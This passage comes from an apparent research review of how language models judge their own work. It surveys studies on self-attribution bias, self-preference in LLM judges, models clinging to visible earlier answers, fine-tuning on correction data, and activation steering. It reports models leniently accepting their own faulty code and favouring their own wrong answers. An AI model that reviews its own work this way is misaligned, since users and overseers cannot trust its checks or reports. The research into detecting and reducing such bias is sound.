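The author models' rates are all close to 15%, while the fresh models' rates run from 8.8% to 43.6%. Llama's large negative gap therefore reflects the models that judged its drafts more than Llama itself. Each family served as both author and fresh reviewer, so some of these differences should cancel out in the total, but not all of them, because GPT-4o mini wrote 34 of the drafts and Llama only 13.

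Guey and Bougault suggest having every other model family judge each draft. This would average out the differences in strictness, but it would still change the model and the conversation at the same time. To isolate the effect of the conversation, the same model would have to judge the edit in both the original conversation and a fresh one, as in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues.

The study also included no bad edits, so it measured how often a model rejected good edits but not whether the model could tell good edits from bad ones. A model that accepted every edit a user suggested would have appeared fully open to correction.

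Some of the rejections may have been sensible. Authors gave 39 reasons for turning down edits, and 38 of those described a flaw in the edit. One author objected that an edit added a required name but ruined the rhyme scheme of a limerick. The checker tested only the listed instructions, so an edit could pass and still make the text worse.

These are good reasons not to treat the result as proof that authorship has no effect. Guey and Bougault say the experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. But the upper end of the interval is only 2.7 points, so these four models, all mid-tier or older systems by 2026, are unlikely to have a strong and general resistance to corrections.

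### Different tasks, different effects

The results look less contradictory when the three designs are next to one another.

| | Khullar and colleagues | Song | Guey and Bougault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate a patch or action | List errors | Accept or reject one edit |
| Origin of the errors | The model's own attempts | Planted in separate sessions | The model's own drafts |
| Where the work appears in the same-conversation version | Assistant's turn | User's turn | Assistant's turn |
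| Fresh reviewer | Same model | Same model | Different model |

Song's result is the easiest to reconcile with the large bias that Khullar and colleagues found. If the bias depends on the work appearing to be the model's own from earlier in the conversation, it shouldn't arise when a user pastes in a faulty version. Both of Song's conditions resemble Khullar and colleagues' baseline, except that one followed an earlier conversation.

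Khullar and colleagues and Guey and Bougault may have reached different results largely because they gave the reviewer different tasks. To give a faulty patch a low rating, a model must find the fault itself. An edit shows where the fault is and how to repair it, so the model only has to compare two versions. If a model searches its own work less carefully than other work, it could rate its own work too highly and still accept a correction to it. Tyen and colleagues found that showing a model the true location of an error improved its results.

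The instructions in IFEval are also unusually clear. A model can see whether a text is in capital letters, but predicting whether a patch will pass hidden tests requires judgment. The authorship effect may depend on some uncertainty about the right answer, since a model has little room to judge its own work leniently when the answer is obvious.

No one has directly tested either explanation. A direct test would have the same model rate its own work, search it for errors and correct them, in both kinds of conversation. The work would need to include both natural errors and correct work. For now, Khullar and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of the conversation, because they kept the model and the text the same. But they tested only short, simple exchanges, not long agent sessions or conversations that software had shortened by summarising the earlier parts.

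### Fresh reviews of newer models' code

Even if a model reviews its work better in a fresh conversation, the review may not be good enough to rely on. Two studies of newer models measured fresh reviews but didn't compare them with reviews in the original conversation.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 medium and hard programming problems. Some drafts went to the model that had written them and some to another model. A new prompt presented the draft as a "submitted solution" and asked for a final version. The reviewing model could not run code.

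| Writer | Reviewer | Accuracy before and after | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts. It corrected 64% of its wrong drafts and spoiled 7% of its right ones, a ratio of almost nine to one. By the earlier formula, it needed only 2.5 to one to break even. Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly better ratio, about 10.6 to one, but gained nothing because its starting accuracy was higher and it needed that same ratio just to break even. It had only 10 wrong drafts, too few for a precise estimate.

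Some of GPT-5.5's gain may have come from solving the problem a second time instead of finding the fault in the draft. Xiang and colleagues did not compare the review with a second independent attempt, so their result shows that the extra pass helped but not why.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got far less encouraging results with ten current models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They collected 109 wrong pieces of code from each model and paired each one with correct code that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all the code in fresh environments, without being told which model had written it, and could write and run their own tests. The table shows how many pieces they rejected per 100 wrong and per 100 correct ones.

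| Reviewer | Wrong code rejected | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 58 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct code from wrong code, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra caught many more errors only because it rejected more than half of all the code. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, these rates imply an AUROC of about 0.68 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra.

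These figures are far from the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in fresh conversations with older models, and the choice of code probably explains much of the difference. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in one attempt. Cuadron and Gupta's agents could run tests and submitted their work only when they judged it finished, so the remaining errors had already passed one round of checking. Pairing each wrong piece of code with a correct one for the same request also prevented a reviewer from doing well just by recognising which problems were hard.

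Even in a fresh environment, some models favored their own code. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct code. This was mostly leniency, since they rejected their own code about 30 percentage points less often whether it was correct or wrong. They were poor at telling correct code from wrong code, whoever had written it.

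Khullar and colleagues measured bias as a change from the model's own rating in a fresh conversation, so they could not have detected this kind of favouritism. If that rating is already too generous to the model's own work, the full bias is larger than the change they reported. Such favouritism is separate from the effect of the conversation, so it limits how much bias a new conversation can remove.

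Cuadron and Gupta also looked at how agents handled their own mistakes when they weren't asked to review them. Each agent worked through 20 coding requests on the same project, each in a new conversation. When one request left tests failing, the agents fixed 8% to 30% of them during the next request. After a single message saying verification had failed, they fixed 28% to 60%. Starting again on the same code without that message did not help.

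## Whether an answer is treated differently because it is the model's own

The GPT models that Cuadron and Gupta tested accepted more of their own faulty code than of other models', even in fresh environments without the earlier conversation. The cause must therefore lie in the code or in how the models interpreted the problem.

An answer can be a model's "own" in several senses. When someone asks a model to reconsider its answer, the context already contains that answer, which is a kind of commitment. The prompt may also include a label stating whose answer it is. A longer answer may have a style that the model can recognise. The wording may also be familiar, meaning that the model gives it a high probability whether or not it wrote it.

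In an ordinary self-review, all four are present at once. Researchers have tried to vary them separately.

### A visible first answer

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. It is hard to measure how much the choice itself adds to a person's confidence, because people can't forget on demand what they chose and how sure they said they were. The effect is easier to measure in a language model because researchers can leave its first answer out of the next prompt.

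Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for each city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model chose correctly about 76% of the time.

They took its confidence from the scores that it gave the two possible answer tokens. If these scores are *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ, confidence in option a is

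exp(*x*ₐ/τ) / [exp(*x*ₐ/τ) + exp(*x*ᵦ/τ)].

The constant τ is a temperature. Kumaran and colleagues set it to 3.3 because that value brought confidence closest to accuracy on a separate set of questions.

The model then saw the question again, followed by its own turn, which contained either its first answer or "xx". A new user message gave advice from another language model and said that the model could change its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also replaced by "xx". The message gave the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could combine any advice with any accuracy. They ran all 36 combinations on 2,000 questions.

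Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible to it and 32.5% when it was hidden. It changed visible answers only when advice disagreed with them, and did so in 39.2% of those cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. The averages imply that Gemma also changed about 12% of hidden answers when it received no advice.

Seeing the answer also made the model overconfident in it. With no advice, average confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden but 0.21 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was visible, although the model had no new information about the city.

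The model was clearly reading the question, not just copying its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking which of two numbers was even, a task on which the model made no mistakes, and sometimes inserting the wrong number in the model's turn as its original answer. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its real ones. It still left about a quarter of the planted errors in place, though in some of these trials the fictitious adviser backed the error.

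Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the prompt than on facts learned in training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. Even with these facts in the prompt, the model changed its earlier answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

Other models behaved similarly, with one exception. For each model, the table shows by how many percentage points a visible answer reduced the overall rate of change, and how often the model changed its answer after disagreement.

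| Model | Reduction when visible | Changed after disagreement, answer hidden | Changed after disagreement, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% |

With no advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden from it and only 0.7% when it could see them. But when the advice disagreed with its answer, it changed the answer almost as often when it was visible as when it was hidden. Commitment to an answer may therefore make a model less likely to change it unprompted, but do little to help it resist disagreement. The reasoning model, o1-preview, also showed the bias, on 150 questions per condition. A small DeepSeek model could not use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement, so Kumaran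 and colleagues did not analyse it further.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint, which was followed by a journal version in 2026, and all the models tested are now old. But the effect also appears in tasks that don't involve latitudes. Khullar and colleagues had models rate every option in multiple-choice questions, pick one, and rate them all again. The models rated the option they had picked higher the second time. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested 19 models on tasks adapted from human studies and also found that models evaluated options more favorably after choosing them.

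Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) describes a related experiment in which GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated opinion then moved towards the essay's position. This is weaker evidence of commitment, because the arguments in the essay could themselves have changed the model's answer. However, the psychologists reported that the shift depended on whether the model was given a free choice of which essay to write, which the arguments alone would not explain.

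### Stubborn and easily swayed

A model that sticks to its answers should be hard to persuade, but Gemma was also far too easy to persuade. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with that of an ideal observer using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its answer and *q* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, confidence should become

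*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a proportionally large drop would leave the model about 37% confident, and it would switch.

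By this formula, a model should switch only when its confidence in its answer, *p*, is lower than the adviser's accuracy, *q*. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence. When the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 77%. This switching point was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%.

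When the adviser instead agreed with a hidden answer, the model's confidence rose only about 10% more than it should have. Kumaran and colleagues point out that this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement doesn't fit a simple account of sycophancy, in which a model would give too much weight to others' views in both cases. It doesn't fit confirmation bias either, since that would favour supporting evidence.

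A model's bias toward its own answer and its overreaction to criticism partly cancel out. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence was 0.30 too low when its first answer was hidden but only 0.09 too high when it was visible. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was 0.34 too low with the answer hidden and 0.01 too high with it visible. With the answer hidden, only the overreaction remained. Hiding a model's answer to make it more open to correction is therefore likely to make it more open to wrong corrections too.

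This may also help explain why the same model can leave an error alone when nobody objects but abandon a right answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" The visible answer is the only influence on the model's review until a user challenges it, and the model gives that challenge too much weight.

### Saying whose answer it is

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the earlier answer had come from another model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, a difference that was not significant.

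They conclude that Gemma sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own. The result rules out simple anchoring, in which any visible answer would pull Gemma towards it. But the prompt described the other model's accuracy as "unknown" and did not describe Gemma's own answer that way. Gemma may therefore have ignored the other model's answer because of its unknown accuracy, not because another model wrote it. Crediting the answer to another model with the same stated accuracy as Gemma's would separate the two explanations.

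The published changes to the prompt are all in the second user message, so the answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn. If so, one sentence about authorship canceled whatever effect the chat template's label had. The original prompt also called the answer "your original answer", so the main experiment tested the combined effect of showing the model its earlier answer and telling it that the answer was its own.

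A stated label can also change ratings when there is no earlier commitment. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no selection could carry a model's writing style. The models then rated one another's selections.

The models first rated the selections without labels. For each model acting as judge, Chae and colleagues then found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, to which the judge had given almost equal ratings. The judge rated each selection in these pairs individually two more times, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false.

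Selections scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were credited to another model. Actual authorship changed the score by only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with its unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 raised selections labelled as its own by 0.28 points and left those credited to another model roughly unchanged. GPT-5.5 didn't raise selections labelled as its own, but lowered those credited to another model by 0.34 points. Six judges both raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those credited to another model.

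Chae and colleagues' shift of 0.43, about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, is similar in size to an effect that Khullar and colleagues called weak. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a patch typically moved a model's rating by less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, or less than 5% of the range. They called this weak because they were comparing it with the much larger shifts they saw when a model rated its own patch in the original conversation. Chae and colleagues had hundreds of matched pairs and no larger effect to compare theirs with.

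The type of judgment probably matters as well. There is no right answer to how original a set of story ideas is, so a label can influence that rating more than it can influence a judgment of an insecure shell command. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It raised ratings of novelty and excitement but lowered those of feasibility. They did not test tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, which matter most for catching errors.

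In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models matched positive and negative words to their own name or a rival's, and began to favour the rival when told that they were the rival. When told it was Gemini, GPT-4o gave every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT in three of four variations. Word matching is very different from checking a proof, but the result suggests that this favouritism depends on the identity given in the prompt rather than on any hidden knowledge the model has of its identity.

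### Recognising its own writing

A model reviewing text in a fresh conversation usually has no label showing who wrote it. If models still favour their own text, a tendency researchers call self-preference, they might be recognising it as their own.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models treat their own writing differently, using summaries of news articles written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed a model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much worse when shown one summary at a time, and almost always denied having written it, regardless of who had.

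All three models favoured their own summaries. To test whether this was because they recognised them, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training made the models more confident in their choices between two summaries. Both scores were average probabilities from such choices, so a general rise in confidence could have moved them together.

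The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own. Swapping made no clear difference for either model on the other set, or for Llama 2 on both sets. Where swapping did change the preference, the label had more influence than anything the models could recognise in the text.

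Style seems to account for some of the preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of three other models and found that the style of the responses affected it. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced the measured preference by a third to a half. Żatuchin also cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, so a model could prefer its own style without recognizing it.

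### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argue in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models prefer text that is predictable to them, and a model's own text is usually the most predictable to it. This would explain self-preference without requiring the model to recognize its own text.

They measured predictability by perplexity. If a model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

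exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Lower perplexity means the wording is more familiar to the model. A text would have a perplexity of 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth.

Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They had language models choose between the same pairs of answers. Most of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, several more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, four of the six models in the main comparison chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

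This is good evidence for those models, but they were small open models, such as Vicuna and Koala, that were already outdated in 2024. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had shown the largest self-preference of the eight models they measured. They found the same preference for familiar text in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but did not test whether authorship had an additional effect.

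Chae and colleagues see their results as evidence against this explanation. Each model's choices of story ingredients were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it, but judges showed no overall preference for them when they were unlabeled. This argument has limited force because a familiar combination of ready-made sentences is not the same as text with low perplexity.

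### Better answers and difficult questions

A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known right answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly when those answers were right. The harmful preference, in which a model favours its own wrong answer, persisted particularly on questions where the model had done badly.

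Measures that use human votes as the standard can count justified preference as bias. In the data used by Wataoka and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as the size of its bias.

An unbiased judge that always picks the better answer could score almost as high. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. They will choose GPT-4's answer 820 times, and the judge will agree with 810 of those choices, or 99%. They will choose the other answer 180 times, but 90 of those choices will be mistakes, so the judge will agree with only 50%. The difference between the two rates, 0.49, would be counted as bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of the actual comparisons that counted,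 so the same effect may account for much of the 0.52.

Even when the right answers are known, a model may vote for its own wrong answer for reasons other than authorship, because a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took questions on which a judge model's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse than the reference. If the judge voted for the replacement just as often, authorship did not explain its votes for its own answer.

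The table gives some of their results, each based on 50 to 145 questions. The summaries come from the same news datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
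| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

On the summaries that provided the original evidence for self-recognition, GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior summary when it had written that summary itself. Across all the tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to poor judgment on difficult questions.

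That percentage can mislead because a judge that flipped a coin would vote for its own answer half the time even when that answer was worse, and the original measure would count all of those votes as self-preference. The correction removes them, so a large reduction was likely for any judge that was often unsure. The percentage is also an average, and the models differed. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B kept a preference of around 20 points on MMLU, and larger models generally kept more of their preference than small ones.

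The correction could have failed if the replacement answers were wrong in different ways from the judge's own. A model that has learned a false fact will approve any answer that repeats it, including its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent with those of the main analysis.

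*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* claims that reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. When they checked this with their correction, reasoning reduced it in some cases, but the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned first.

### Blind comparisons

Żatuchin looked for self-preference in data from an earlier study, in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Each model judged descriptions written by all five, including itself, so the results formed a five-by-five grid of judges and writers for each type of item.

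A high score in the grid can mean that a text appeals to every judge, or that a judge likes model-written text in general. Żatuchin removed both effects and measured how much more often a model chose a description when that model had written it. The increase was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Reassigning which judge counted as the author produced an increase at least as large in 17 of 120 possible arrangements.

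The study would probably have detected a premium of five points, but it could easily have missed one of two or three. The models shared a far larger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which all five chose over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. People chose GPT-4's 36% of the time. Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the counts are public. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

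Newer models gave a similar result in the unlabelled part of the experiment by Chae and colleagues. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, and Kimi K2.6 rated its own more than a point higher. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found that judges favoured their own selections by 0.003 points on the seven-point scale.

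This figure excludes two judges whose ratings barely varied. For every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. Including these judges raised the premium to 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant in an analysis that let it vary between judges. That analysis also showed large differences between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every model is impartial. Żatuchin describes another study in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

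Models can also favour answers from related models even when the average effect is close to zero. Żatuchin cites experiments in which judges favoured answers from models in their own family by roughly 3 to 12 points. Related models often share training data and style, so this result is more consistent with a preference for familiar text than with self-recognition.

### The meanings that hold up

Of the four meanings of "own", the evidence is strongest for an earlier answer that the model can see. Seeing such an answer changed models' actions as well as their ratings. The effect appeared in four of the five models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, and two alternative explanations did not account for it. But it may depend on the model also being told that the answer is its own. Telling the model this has a smaller effect by itself, which Chae and colleagues showed clearly in current models,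 though only for matters of taste.

The evidence that models favour their own output because they recognise it is much weaker. Some models can pick out their own text when they see it next to another's, but the evidence linking this ability to favouritism comes mainly from models trained to recognise their own text. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries disappeared in a fair comparison. Familiar wording is a more plausible reason for the preference that remains in some models. It could also explain why the GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's study were lenient towards their own code.

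None of the four alone explains the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found. The bias was often weak when the patch in the model's turn came from another model, and weak when a fresh prompt only called the patch the model's own. It seems to require both text the model actually wrote and a conversation that presents the text as the model's work. Familiar wording might make that presentation more convincing, or the model might check familiar text less carefully once the text appears settled. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to rewrite a model's patch in another style and leave it in the original turn.

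## Causes in the network and in training, and what training repairs

Most of the experiments so far changed the conversation but not the model. Researchers have also looked for causes inside the model by retraining it on different text or altering its internal activity while it writes.

### Correction words in the training data

A chat model learns how to reply partly through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in a set of example replies. These replies are usually finished text with any mistakes already removed, so the model rarely sees an assistant make a mistake and then correct it.

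Tsui checked this by counting correction markers, such as "Wait", "But", "However", "No" and "Hmm", in eight public datasets.

| Training data | Markers in the median example | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Five sets of ordinary instruction data | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 |

The last two sets contain long working by reasoning models. So does s1K-1.1, but its median is zero, which doesn't fit the pattern. There is a similar contrast in models' replies to the school maths problems, which contained 179.5% more markers when the error was in the user's message than when it was in the model's own turn.

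These counts are per example, and a reasoning model's working can run to thousands of words, so length alone accounts for part of the difference. A marker also does not always signal a correction. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer during a model's reasoning and found that it often jumped at one point. A "wait" before the jump usually came with some rethinking, while one after it mostly introduced a recheck of an answer the model had already reached.

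### What fine-tuning changed

Tsui tested whether the training data matters by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, none longer than 1,024 tokens. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Planted errors | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Blind spot rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 83% → 9% |
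| School problems | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97% → 35% |
| Real model solutions | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 89% → 21% |

The average blind spot rate fell by 76%. Most of this improvement is real, but some of it occurred because the rate also falls when the model gets worse at correcting the user's errors, as it did on two of the three sets. If its accuracy on those errors had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen by about 67%.

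The length limit had removed most of the mathematical examples, and over 98% of the remaining training examples were about other subjects. The training can't have taught the model much mathematics, yet the model corrected far more mathematical errors afterwards. This is good evidence that it learned a behavior it could apply to knowledge it already had.

It is harder to say which part of the examples taught it. A reasoning model's working is longer than an ordinary reply, goes in small steps, and often continues after reaching a possible answer. Any of these habits could keep a model from ending its turn at the planted answer. Tsui reports that a control run on the same data suggests the error-correction content caused a large share of the reduction. But the solutions left in the control still involved ruling out multiple-choice options one by one, which is a lot like making an error and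 correcting it.

The experiment also shows that adding such examples shrinks the gap, but it does not show that their absence created it. Testing that would require training two models from the same starting point on data that differed only in whether it contained corrections.

Training can also teach a model to use the language of correction without making its corrections any better. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed models as they wrote by amplifying an unrelated concept inside the network. In one case, they amplified a concept related to body positions while Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability. The model wrote about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and returned to probability. Llama-3.3-70B recovered openly in this way in 3.8% of replies, and four smaller models did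 so in under 1%.

When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful. Tsui fine-tuned a model of the same size and saw accuracy rise. The two results are compatible because the disturbance in McKenzie's experiment continued during the second attempt, so even a model that had noticed the problem would have struggled to fix it. McKenzie and colleagues treat their result as a test of one training recipe.

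### Reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models train on far more of this material. Two of the models Tsui tested were Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning traces. The 70-billion-parameter version corrected 91.6% of the errors in school problems when they were in its own turn and 88.9% when they were in the user's, so its blind spot rate was slightly negative. The rate was also slightly negative on the real solutions, but 11% on the trivial questions.

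The 8-billion-parameter version had almost no blind spot on the real solutions but a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions. It corrected 90.6% of sums like 1 + 1 = 3 when they came from a user but, despite extensive training in self-correction, only 46.2% when they were its own.

The blind spot was small or negative in the other reasoning models. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison because the same network can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on.

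This complicates the explanation from training data. Both modes use the same parameters, so the network had clearly learned from the correction examples, but in one mode the model hardly used what it had learned. According to Tsui, the chat template puts the model into one of two distinct patterns of writing. Training seems to tie the habit of correction to a particular kind of text, and the habit doesn't automatically spread to other kinds.

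All the reasoning models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests cover only whether a model continues past a planted error. Judging finished work is a separate problem, for which Khullar and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias.

### One added word

Several reasoning models often began with "Wait" when they continued from a planted error. QwQ-32B did so in about three quarters of the school problems. Tsui therefore added "Wait" after the error in the turns of the 14 non-reasoning models. The next table gives their average accuracy.

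| Condition | Trivial questions | School problems | Real model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, plus "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, plus "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, plus "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and brought five of six ordinary models to within 2.5 points of their reasoning counterparts. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, remained ten points behind.

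All three words make it hard for the model to stop. On the trivial questions, they raised accuracy about equally, to roughly the level for errors in the user's turn. This suggests that the models' main problem there was ending the turn too early. On the school problems, "Wait" beat "But" by more than 18 points, so the meaning of the word must matter as well. The comparison doesn't include a neutral word such as "So", which would have helped to measure the effect of continuing by itself.

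Results also varied widely between models. On the real solutions, "Wait" raised phi-4 from 9.2% to 32.8%, less than half of the 71.4% it reached when the errors were in the user's turn. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 24.6% to 46.0%, above the 35.9% it reached when the errors were in the user's turn.

Using the word as a remedy has the same weakness as asking a model to review its answer. It may lead the model to abandon right answers, and a benchmark that contains only errors can't be used to measure how often that happens.

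### A direction for the conversational role

As a model reads a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in context. If the model processes the same error differently in the two turns, the activations should differ too.

Tsui recorded them at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference over *N* items:

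*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ᵢ,internal − *h*ᵢ,external).

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of activations for item *i*. The result, *d*, is the conversational-role direction. To test whether it affects behaviour, Tsui subtracted multiples of *d* at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own turn. This technique, called activation steering, pushes the activations towards what they would be if the error were the user's, but leaves the text unchanged.

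As controls, Tsui added the direction instead of subtracting it, and tried a random direction of the same length. The table gives accuracy for errors in the model's own turn when the change was three times *d*. The last column gives accuracy for errors in the user's turn without steering.

| Model and errors | No steering | *d* subtracted | *d* added | Random direction | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
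| Llama-3.1-8B, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school | 1.9% | 25.8% | 0% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, real solutions | 2.0% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school | 19.0% | 31.4% | 16.3% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, real solutions | 14.1% | 20.5% | 10.0% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

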